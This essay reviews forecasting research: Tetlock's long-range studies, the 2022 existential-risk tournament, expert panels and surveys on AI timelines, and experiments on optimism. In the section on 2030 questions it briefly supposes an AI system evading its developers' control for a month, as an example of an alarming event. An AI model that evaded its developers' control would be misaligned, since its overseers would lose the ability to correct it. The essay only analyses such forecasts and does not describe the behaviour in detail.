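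The "chimp" in the study gave each of the three possible answers a probability of one-third, rather than picking one at random and being certain of it, as a dart-throwing chimpanzee would. This cautious forecast is surprisingly hard to beat. Suppose we score each question by adding up the squared gaps for all three outcomes, as Brier originally did. The chimp always scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.67. Suppose an expert picks the right answer half the time, which is well above chance. If she puts 80% on her choice and 10% on each of the others, she scores 0.06 when she is right and 1.46 when she is wrong. Her average is 0.76, worse than the chimp's. If she put 50% on her choice and 25% on each of the others, her average would be 0.63, better than the chimp's.

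An expert can therefore know a good deal and still lose to the chimp through overconfidence, and the experts' record fits this explanation. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, about 73% of the events they called sure things happened, as did about 15% of those to which they gave little or no chance. Those figures show bad calibration, but random guessing would not have separated the two groups so well.

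The choice of questions also made the experts look worse. In Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that Tetlock left out questions that experts would have considered dumb, such as whether France would invade Germany within a year. Experts would have answered such questions almost perfectly, and so done better than the chimp. Caplan concludes that experts make overconfident predictions about controversial matters, but that the study doesn't show they are wrong about matters on which they agree.

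He is right about that, but the defence is limited because much of what people most want to know about the future is controversial. On those questions, the experts forecast less accurately than a rule that simply continued the recent trend. That result is more damaging to the experts than the comparison with the chimp.

### Forecasts for 2013 and 2022

Tetlock also asked a few people to forecast much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997 he collected their forecasts for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which could be checked in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, then scored them. It is one of very few studies to score probabilities given 25 years in advance.

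One set of questions was about how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons and back the claim with a test explosion. The other, which Tetlock asked only in 1997, was about whether countries' borders would change or regions would break away. He chose these subjects because they change slowly, but not so slowly that anyone could get a perfect score by ruling out change. Someone forecasting twenty-five years ahead might know which countries were trying to build a bomb, but could not reasonably name the American president.

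The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. "Base rate every time" means giving every country a probability equal to the event's actual frequency over that period. No forecaster could have known those frequencies in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** how often the event happened | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
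| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Base rate every time | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** how often the event happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base rate every time | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over all three periods, the nuclear experts had an average score of 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. On average, the experts gave a probability of 72% to cases where a country went nuclear within twenty-five years and 9% to cases where it didn't, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts were therefore not simply giving every country a high probability. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts.

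Border experts did no better than non-experts, averaging 0.097 against 0.092 (lower is better), a difference that could easily be chance. Errors on borders also grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead. Part of that growth came from border changes being much more common over twenty-five years than over five, which left more room for error. But the forecasters' advantage over the base rate also shrank, from a score about a third better at five years to one about an eighth better at twenty-five.

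So how far ahead forecasts were useful depended on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear forecasts held up better because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political scientists have no comparably firm principles for predicting when borders will move. This explanation is plausible and fits the success of climate models, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. With only two subjects to compare, many other differences could explain the gap.

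One of the 1997 forecasters reasoned that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them. The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were close to declaring that they had one, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. According to Tetlock and colleagues, this view was common among the experts but not among the other forecasters. Someone could have reached it by asking a few simple questions about each country, such as whether it had a weapons programme and whether it felt its survival was threatened.

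### How much weight the results can bear

The study had only 13 participants in 1988, four of them nuclear experts, and 34 in 1997, including 11 nuclear experts and nine border experts. Participants counted as experts largely on their own description of their work. They spent only about a minute on each country.

The nuclear result also depends on only three countries, because India, Pakistan and North Korea account for all the cases in which the answer was yes. Experts who understood those three would have looked like good forecasters in general. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had also acquired the bomb, the experts' advantage would have been slightly larger, and it would have survived even if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed. That makes pure luck a less likely explanation, though it doesn't show that the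 experts would have the same skill on other subjects.

The probability scale ran from 0 to 1 in tenths. Forecasters had to round any chance below 5% to zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. The rounding did little harm to the Brier scores, but it made a 4% chance indistinguishable from one in a million, so the scale would be nearly useless for judging the risk of a catastrophe.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and that the period was fairly calm. The result refutes the claim that long-range political forecasting is always impossible. It doesn't show how often such forecasting is possible, because nobody has a representative sample of the questions people might ask about the next twenty-five years.

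### The same people on nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The experts gave a lower probability of such an attack in the first twenty-five years than the other group did, and they scored better because none took place. But the two groups gave almost the same probability for the whole century, so the experts' better scores don't help estimate the risk by 2097.

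This agreement may be partly an illusion. If the risk is constant, a 5% chance over ten years becomes 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, over a hundred, which is what the experts gave. A 13% chance over ten years becomes 75%, far above the non-experts' 42%. The non-experts may have expected the danger to fall, or they may have raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer, as most forecasters in the study did on other questions. (Averages also hide disagreement within a group, which lowers the total somewhat, so the formula is only a rough check.)

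Forecasters' general outlook mattered more in longer-range forecasts. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher risks of war, and the correlation between that belief and the risk they gave rose from 0.55 for the ten-year forecasts to 0.77 for the hundred-year ones. Forecasters had little evidence about the 2090s, so they presumably relied more on their theory of how the world works. A long-range forecast of this kind is therefore mostly useful as a statement of that theory, and a critic should examine the theory instead of the percentage.

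Forecasters who thought deterrence was robust had better scores up to 2022, but those scores reflect only the history that happened. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73, and people would now be praising the forecasters who worried more. Tetlock and colleagues think that researchers who study catastrophes should instead use a logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(f) if an event she gave probability f happens. If a war happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecaster who said 1% (0.98) from one who said 5% (0.90). Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 3.0, so the logarithmic score penalises the first forecaster much more for nearly ruling the war out.

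### A tournament about human extinction

Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* describes a later project in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events, mostly over periods of a year or less. About 2% of them did so well that Tetlock called them "superforecasters". In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped found, asked superforecasters about humanity's survival.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters and half were experts, mostly on AI, climate change, nuclear war or biological threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then in groups that mixed superforecasters and experts. They could revise their forecasts along the way. They debated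 59 broad questions, which the institute now counts as 172, presumably because many asked about several dates.

Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers paid for accuracy on questions about the nearer future, for arguments that persuaded other participants, and for correctly guessing other people's forecasts. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000, so extinction could count as having happened even if a few people survived.

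The typical superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the typical expert at about 6%, according to Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 0.4% and 3%. The two groups disagreed most about things that had never happened, and agreed much more closely where they had plenty of past data, as with global warming.

Participants hardly changed their minds after months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly on questions about the distant future, where they would never be proven wrong. They point out that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants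 were.

The first observation is weak evidence of bias, because someone who believes Shapira's Icarus graph should also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later. The second is harder to explain this way, because a person can hold an unusual view of the future and still know that it is unusual.

The discussions may also have failed for more ordinary reasons. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many of his fellow superforecasters thought, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, that recent progress in AI was hype. The organisers also asked each participant to cover at least fifteen questions, which left little time for the main disagreements.

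Doubts about AI progress only partly explained the superforecasters' low estimates. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction by AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. By Alexander's reading, most participants thought such AI would probably arrive by 2100. Much of the dispute was therefore about what would happen after it arrived, and faster progress may not settle that.

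### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

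| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

They made the opposite mistake about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

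In these examples, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, but a different mix of subjects might have put one group clearly ahead. A forecaster's record on AI is therefore a better guide to whether to trust her about AI than her overall average, which can hide large errors in one field.

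Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which suited the rules, but they would do badly in a year when a trend broke. Still, simple extrapolation had also beaten the average expert in Tetlock's first study, so a commentator with a bold forecast for the next three years should have to beat it.

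The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it was more accurate than predicting no change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

### Whether a good record supports a view of 2100

The institute hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with any of these estimates, and the most accurate group was not clearly more optimistic or pessimistic than the least accurate.

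A good near-term record is therefore a poor reason to adopt someone's optimism or pessimism about the end of the century. If a superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4%, her record shows that she handles evidence well on questions she can check, but not that 0.4% is a better estimate than 3%. If an expert foresaw the mathematics results, they support her view of how fast AI improves. Most of the disagreement is about AI's consequences, though, so the results don't prove that it will be disastrous.

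Alexander had given a 33% chance of extinction by AI, and he lowered it to between 20% and 25% when he saw how far both groups in the tournament were from him. It is reasonable to give some weight to disagreement from so many informed people. But he also gave weight to the superforecasters' record, and the accuracy results, which came out two years later, weaken that reason for lowering his estimate.

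Some long-run estimates can still be better than others despite the lack of a correlation, but they have to be judged by the quality of each side's argument, including whether it identifies a mechanism and whether that mechanism has ever operated in a similar case. The lack of a correlation is also no reason to take the midpoint of the two groups' estimates, because the true risk could be higher than the experts' figure or lower than the superforecasters'.

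The test may also have been too weak to find a real connection. It had only 38 questions, and several of them, such as the one about hydrogen, have little to do with how humanity might end. The participants were also similar in ability, which makes a correlation hard to see. Among the groups the institute compared, such as superforecasters and experts, the most and least accurate were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

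The 25-year study gives some reason to think that skill can last, because the nuclear experts forecast better than the non-experts at both five and twenty-five years. But the same knowledge, about which governments wanted a bomb and who might stop them, remained relevant throughout. If AI changes society as much as industrialisation did, knowing how fast AI's test scores rose in the 2020s may be of little help in forecasting the 2080s.

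### What the 2030 questions could add

The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030, eight years after people made the forecasts. The institute can then check whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight, and whether accuracy over eight years is related to views about 2100.

Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Suppose a reader initially thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. If Bostrom does affirm it, her confidence in the experts' figure should rise from 50% to 90%. If he doesn't, her confidence in the superforecasters' figure should rise only to about 52%, because both groups thought that outcome was by far the more likely.

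Even a "yes" would mainly be evidence about when the threshold is reached. Other questions are more directly about AI's effects on society, such as how many people in rich countries will be in the labour force and how much of the American economy will consist of software and information services. If these figures barely moved even though AI passed every test, that would support Kapoor and colleagues' view that institutions set the pace. Further questions cover global temperature, deadly international health emergencies and casualties from nuclear weapons.

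In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that bear more directly on the danger from AI. It brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

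Any such question can shift a person's estimate only so much, because her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose a worried participant sees a 25% chance that some alarming event, such as an AI system evading its developers' control for a month, will happen by 2030. If the event would raise her estimate of the overall risk from 20% to 35%, then its absence must lower her estimate to 15%, since 0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 15 = 20. Even then, her estimate would be more than a hundred times the sceptics'. The two sides would come close together by 2030 only if events badly surprised at least one of them or many smaller results pointed the same way.

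## What experts and the public now expect at each horizon

The participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Researchers have since put newer questions about AI to experts, forecasters, staff at an AI company and tens of thousands of ordinary people, and the answers seem to conflict. One prominent group thinks AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027, while a panel of experts gives a median date of 2050 for a milestone that sounds similar. The gap comes partly from real disagreement and partly from differences between the questions.

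### The next five years

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its staff about the future of AI while a polling firm surveyed the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 1,334 staff with those of 10,980 American adults. Some of the figures below come from two news reports on the study, NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

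| Expectation for 2030 | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Share of the respondent's own work that AI will be able to do | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of the respondent's own work | 5% | Over half |
| Economic growth implied by the median answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Anthropic staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do today. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of each group think it can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expect AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

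TecnoAndroid argues that if Anthropic's staff were more hopeful because they have access to better models, they would also rate today's AI more highly. That is a fair point, but staff may know how quickly unreleased models are improving. They may also be biased, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and the company's value depends on investors expecting it too. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It will be easier to do so in about a year, when anyone can check the claim about 2027.

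The researchers calculated the growth figures from people's other answers. At 17.1% a year, the American economy would double about every four and a half years. Even the public's 5.4% is more than twice last year's growth of 2.2%. Yet most Anthropic staff also expect American unemployment, now 4.2%, to exceed 12% in 2030. Whether a forecast of such high growth and unemployment is hopeful depends on values, which Danaher separates from facts.

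The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects even faster change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Until then, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, and he had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

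A report from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, changed their minds most. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as it had been historically, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that was under 4% in their most aggressive forecast.

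They then estimated the date in several ways. Most of their simple extrapolations, such as continuing the recent trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can automate, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The methods give fairly similar dates, but they aren't independent. They depend heavily on recent data from one company, and some of those data are staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

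Outsiders can't check much of this. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried herself, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and notes that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can shift such a date a lot.

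*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Good forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence, but after a surprise that large, the group should also trust its model less. The group says it could not reach strong conclusions about where the model went wrong.

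Some of the most alarming near-term warnings include no probabilities. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Even among the people most worried about AI, few expect this so soon. "Reasonable" could mean 5% or 40%, so if neither event has happened by next summer, nobody will be able to say how wrong he was.

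### Why one date is 2027 and another 2050

The 2050 date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far longer than most people spend on an opinion poll.

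For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists answered questions in April and May 2026. One was about artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
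- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The AI must also be commercially available. The panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and then the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming it happened, the median experts' dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

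So 2050 is not the date by which the typical expert thinks this is as likely as not to happen. It applies only if the milestone comes this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from different questions don't strictly multiply.)

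| Who, and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |

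Comparing the first row with the third exaggerates the disagreement. AI could replace AI researchers while still doing badly at law or management, so a forecaster could, without contradiction, expect the first milestone in 2027 and the third much later.

The second row is a fairer comparison, but its definitions make the gap more puzzling. The AI Futures Project's definition requires beating the top experts, which is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, the panel's threshold. If the two groups otherwise agreed, the project should give the later date, but its lowest figure for the end of 2027 is well above the panel's figure for twelve years later.

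LEAP's other conditions have the opposite effect. A company might keep its best system for its own research instead of selling it, the system might at first cost too much, and half the panel might take some time to agree that it qualified. These delays could plausibly account for a few years of the gap, but they seem unlikely to account for more than a decade. A footnote in the institute's article describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is close to the AI Futures Project's wording, so differences in definition would explain even less of the gap.

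Timing may explain some of the rest, since LEAP's experts answered six months before METR's report. Their answers had also begun to look cautious before the survey closed. One question asked for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened with over seven months to go.

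Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier LEAP survey that found the same pattern, with AI's test results outpacing most panelists' near-term expectations. Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI. These underestimates are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not as far as 2027, because good results on software tests don't show that AI can do 90% of the tasks in every office job.

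The remaining disagreement seems to be about how the world works. A superhuman AI researcher would have to speed up its own improvement to become better than everyone at almost everything within months. People who expect the pace to depend on organisations and institutions would put these two milestones much further apart. Scott Alexander's median forecast of 2034 for AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs falls between the two camps.

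LEAP has already had trouble with its questions, including one that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, panelists had to choose among these scenarios with no way to reject them all. The question also asked them to predict how the panel would judge progress in 2030, which isn't the same as giving each scenario a probability. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if she sees no chance that most panelists will choose it. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

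### The next ten to twenty years

LEAP participants also forecast how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale from the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 a change comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. If level 9 is the transformative threshold, experts put the chance of crossing it by 2040 at 35% (levels 9 and 10 combined), and superforecasters put it at about 32%.

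That 35% is higher than the 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039, perhaps because experts think AI can transform society without beating good professionals in every office job. The gap may also arise because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. A few people with extreme views can raise an average a lot. If nine people say 10% and one says 100%, the average is 19% and the median is 10%.

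Expectations rose slightly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Among people who answered both times, experts' mean forecast went from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered it by that much.

In LEAP, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. But 68.4% of experts also expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the same period. The two shares of experts add up to more than 100%, so if every expert answered both questions, at least a quarter of them hold both views.

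An older Pew Research Center survey gave a much gloomier picture of public opinion over the same twenty years. According to WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*, only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. About twice as many expected a negative effect, so roughly half gave neither answer. Among experts, 56% expected a positive effect, almost the same as in LEAP.

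Polls about present feelings also find more worry than enthusiasm. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. These shares have hardly changed since June 2025. Bull (2026) reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Someone can think that and still expect good results, so the figure reflects what people want more than what they predict.

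The answers also depend on whether people are asked about society or about themselves. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll in which 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. A third saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. That figure is the share of people who see a high risk, not the probability of extinction or the public's estimate of it.

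Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 found a different order of worries. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*, 64% feared job losses and 56% feared that people would lose the ability to think for themselves. The least common fear on the list, at 27%, was that a rogue AI would destroy civilisation. When respondents chose their three biggest hopes for AI, 48% included cures for diseases such as cancer.

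Hope and fear often occur in the same person. Anthropic had a version of Claude interview more than 80,000 of its users in 159 countries. The Insider's *Anthropic опросила более 80 тысяч пользователей чат-бота Claude* reports that those who relied on AI most for emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. People who choose to use Claude and agree to an interview aren't typical of the public, but that matters less when comparing users with each other. Users in Africa and South Asia were twice as likely as those in Europe and America to say that nothing about AI worried them, so the American polls are a poor guide to what people worldwide expect.

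Elon University's *Poll* covered a shorter period. Americans expected AI to do more harm than good by 2035 to each of 12 human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence. Different people answered different questions in this poll and in LEAP's survey, so comparing the poll with LEAP's twenty-year results can't show that people expect a bad decade followed by a better one. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same outcome at both dates.

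### The next thousand years

In the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, 22 participants, some worried about AI risk and others sceptical, answered questions about two very different periods. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls the project an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, also presents the project.

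The study defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The worried group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% are estimates of the probability of this event. Neither group's estimate changed much during the study, much as in the 2022 tournament. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found that would be settled by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty.

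The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups gave much more similar answers about the next thousand years.

| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two rows differ in both the period and the event, so the longer horizon alone may not explain why the disagreement seems to mostly disappear in the second. "Severe harm" included extinction, major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being. A future in which billions of people are alive and miserable would count in the second row but not the first. Separating the effect of the longer period from that of the broader definition would also require both groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe within a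 thousand years and of severe harm by 2100.

Under the formula for cumulative risk, the sceptics' 0.12% for the roughly eighty years to 2100 would grow to only about 1.5% over a thousand years if the yearly risk stayed constant. They gave 30%, so they must either expect the danger to rise a great deal after 2100 or think the milder kinds of harm much more likely than a catastrophe.

For the worried group, the same calculation gives a very different result. A constant 20% every eighty years would grow to about 94% over a thousand years, yet they gave 40%, and for a broader set of harms. They must therefore expect the danger to fall steeply. If humanity reaches 2100 without an existential catastrophe, their figures leave at most about a 25% chance of severe harm from AI over the following nine centuries. (These are group medians, so individual members may not hold exactly this view.)

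The worried group's forecasts therefore fit the "time of perils" idea, with great danger this century and much less for those who survive it. The sceptics are confident about this century but considerably less so about the next nine. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. The two groups' agreement doesn't make 30% or 40% accurate, since neither has a record of forecasting over centuries. But quoting only the 0.12% makes the sceptics sound much more relaxed about AI than they are.

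## Experiments on why people lean towards hope or gloom

People's answers to questions about the future may reflect their general outlook as well as the evidence. In one of the AI polls, Americans thought AI was worse for society than for themselves. Psychologists have found a similar split on subjects unrelated to AI. They have also tested why people think the world is getting worse, and whether audiences reward writers who say it is.

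### Hopeful for themselves, worried for their country

Shrikanth, Szpunar and Szpunar (2018), in *Staying positive in a dystopian future*, asked 691 people in the United States and Canada to list things about the future that excited or worried them. Participants listed more hopes than worries for their own lives, but more worries than hopes for their country.

People listed moderately more worries than hopes about the country, with a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, about two people in three listed more worries. Peña and Rajaram (2025) got a similar result in *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking?*. Given five minutes for each list, 88 American students wrote down an average of between five and six worries about the United States and about four hopes.

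Peña and Rajaram then tried to shift the balance by showing students cheerful or gloomy examples beforehand, some of them supposedly written by other students. Across four experiments, the surplus of worries stayed about the same. But they discarded 53 of the 149 people they recruited for the second experiment, including 22 who had rated the cheerful examples as neutral or negative and may have been among the gloomiest participants. In a supplementary experiment, students who saw neutral examples did not list significantly more worries than hopes, so the surplus doesn't always appear.

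A person can also list more worries than hopes and still expect things to go well. Suppose a student lists six worries, each with a 5% chance of coming true, and four hopes, each with an 80% chance. She expects about three of the hopes and probably none of the worries to come true, but she would count as pessimistic in the experiment.

Researchers have found pessimism about the nation in Britain, France, Turkey and North America, but not in China. In *Self-Positivity Bias Strong in US, Absent in China*, Americans were gloomier about their country than about themselves, while Chinese participants given the same task had balanced views of both.

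Chinese participants might have felt awkward about rating their country below themselves. Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026) avoided the direct comparison in *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright as their personal future* by asking some people only about their own lives and others only about China. Each participant imagined a specific event at each of three distances into the future and rated it from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The table gives the average ratings from 226 students and 220 other adults.

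| | Next week | Next year | In 10–15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own life | 4.84 | 5.40 | 5.36 |
| Students, China | 4.83 | 5.31 | 5.67 |
| Adults, own life | 5.38 | 5.87 | 5.74 |
| Adults, China | 5.22 | 5.52 | 5.79 |

The differences between personal and national ratings were not statistically significant, and every average was above the neutral score of 4, even though the researchers collected the answers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Wang and colleagues mention strong national identity, satisfaction with the country and positive news coverage as possible reasons. Some participants may have been reluctant to criticise China, even without a comparison. But the results make it unlikely that all people are naturally pessimistic about their countries.

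The North American gap appears both when people think about next week and when they think about what these psychologists call the distant future, usually five to ten years ahead. In China, people imagined better events for next year and for ten to fifteen years ahead than for next week. Neither pattern matches the common view that the next few years will be good and the decades after them dangerous, so writers who hold that view probably didn't get it from this bias alone.

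How close people feel to a group may explain part of the gap. Berntsen and Rubin (2024), in *Collectives Closer to the Self Are Anticipated to Have a Brighter Future*, argue that people extend their optimism about themselves to groups they feel part of. If so, closeness matters more than whether people are thinking about an individual or a group, and they might be gloomier still about humanity as a whole. Szpunar (2026), in *Autobiographical Memory and Its Role in Collective Cognition*, reports four studies that fit this idea. Memories of shared experiences in neighbourhoods, workplaces and nations made people identify more with the group and expect a better future for it.

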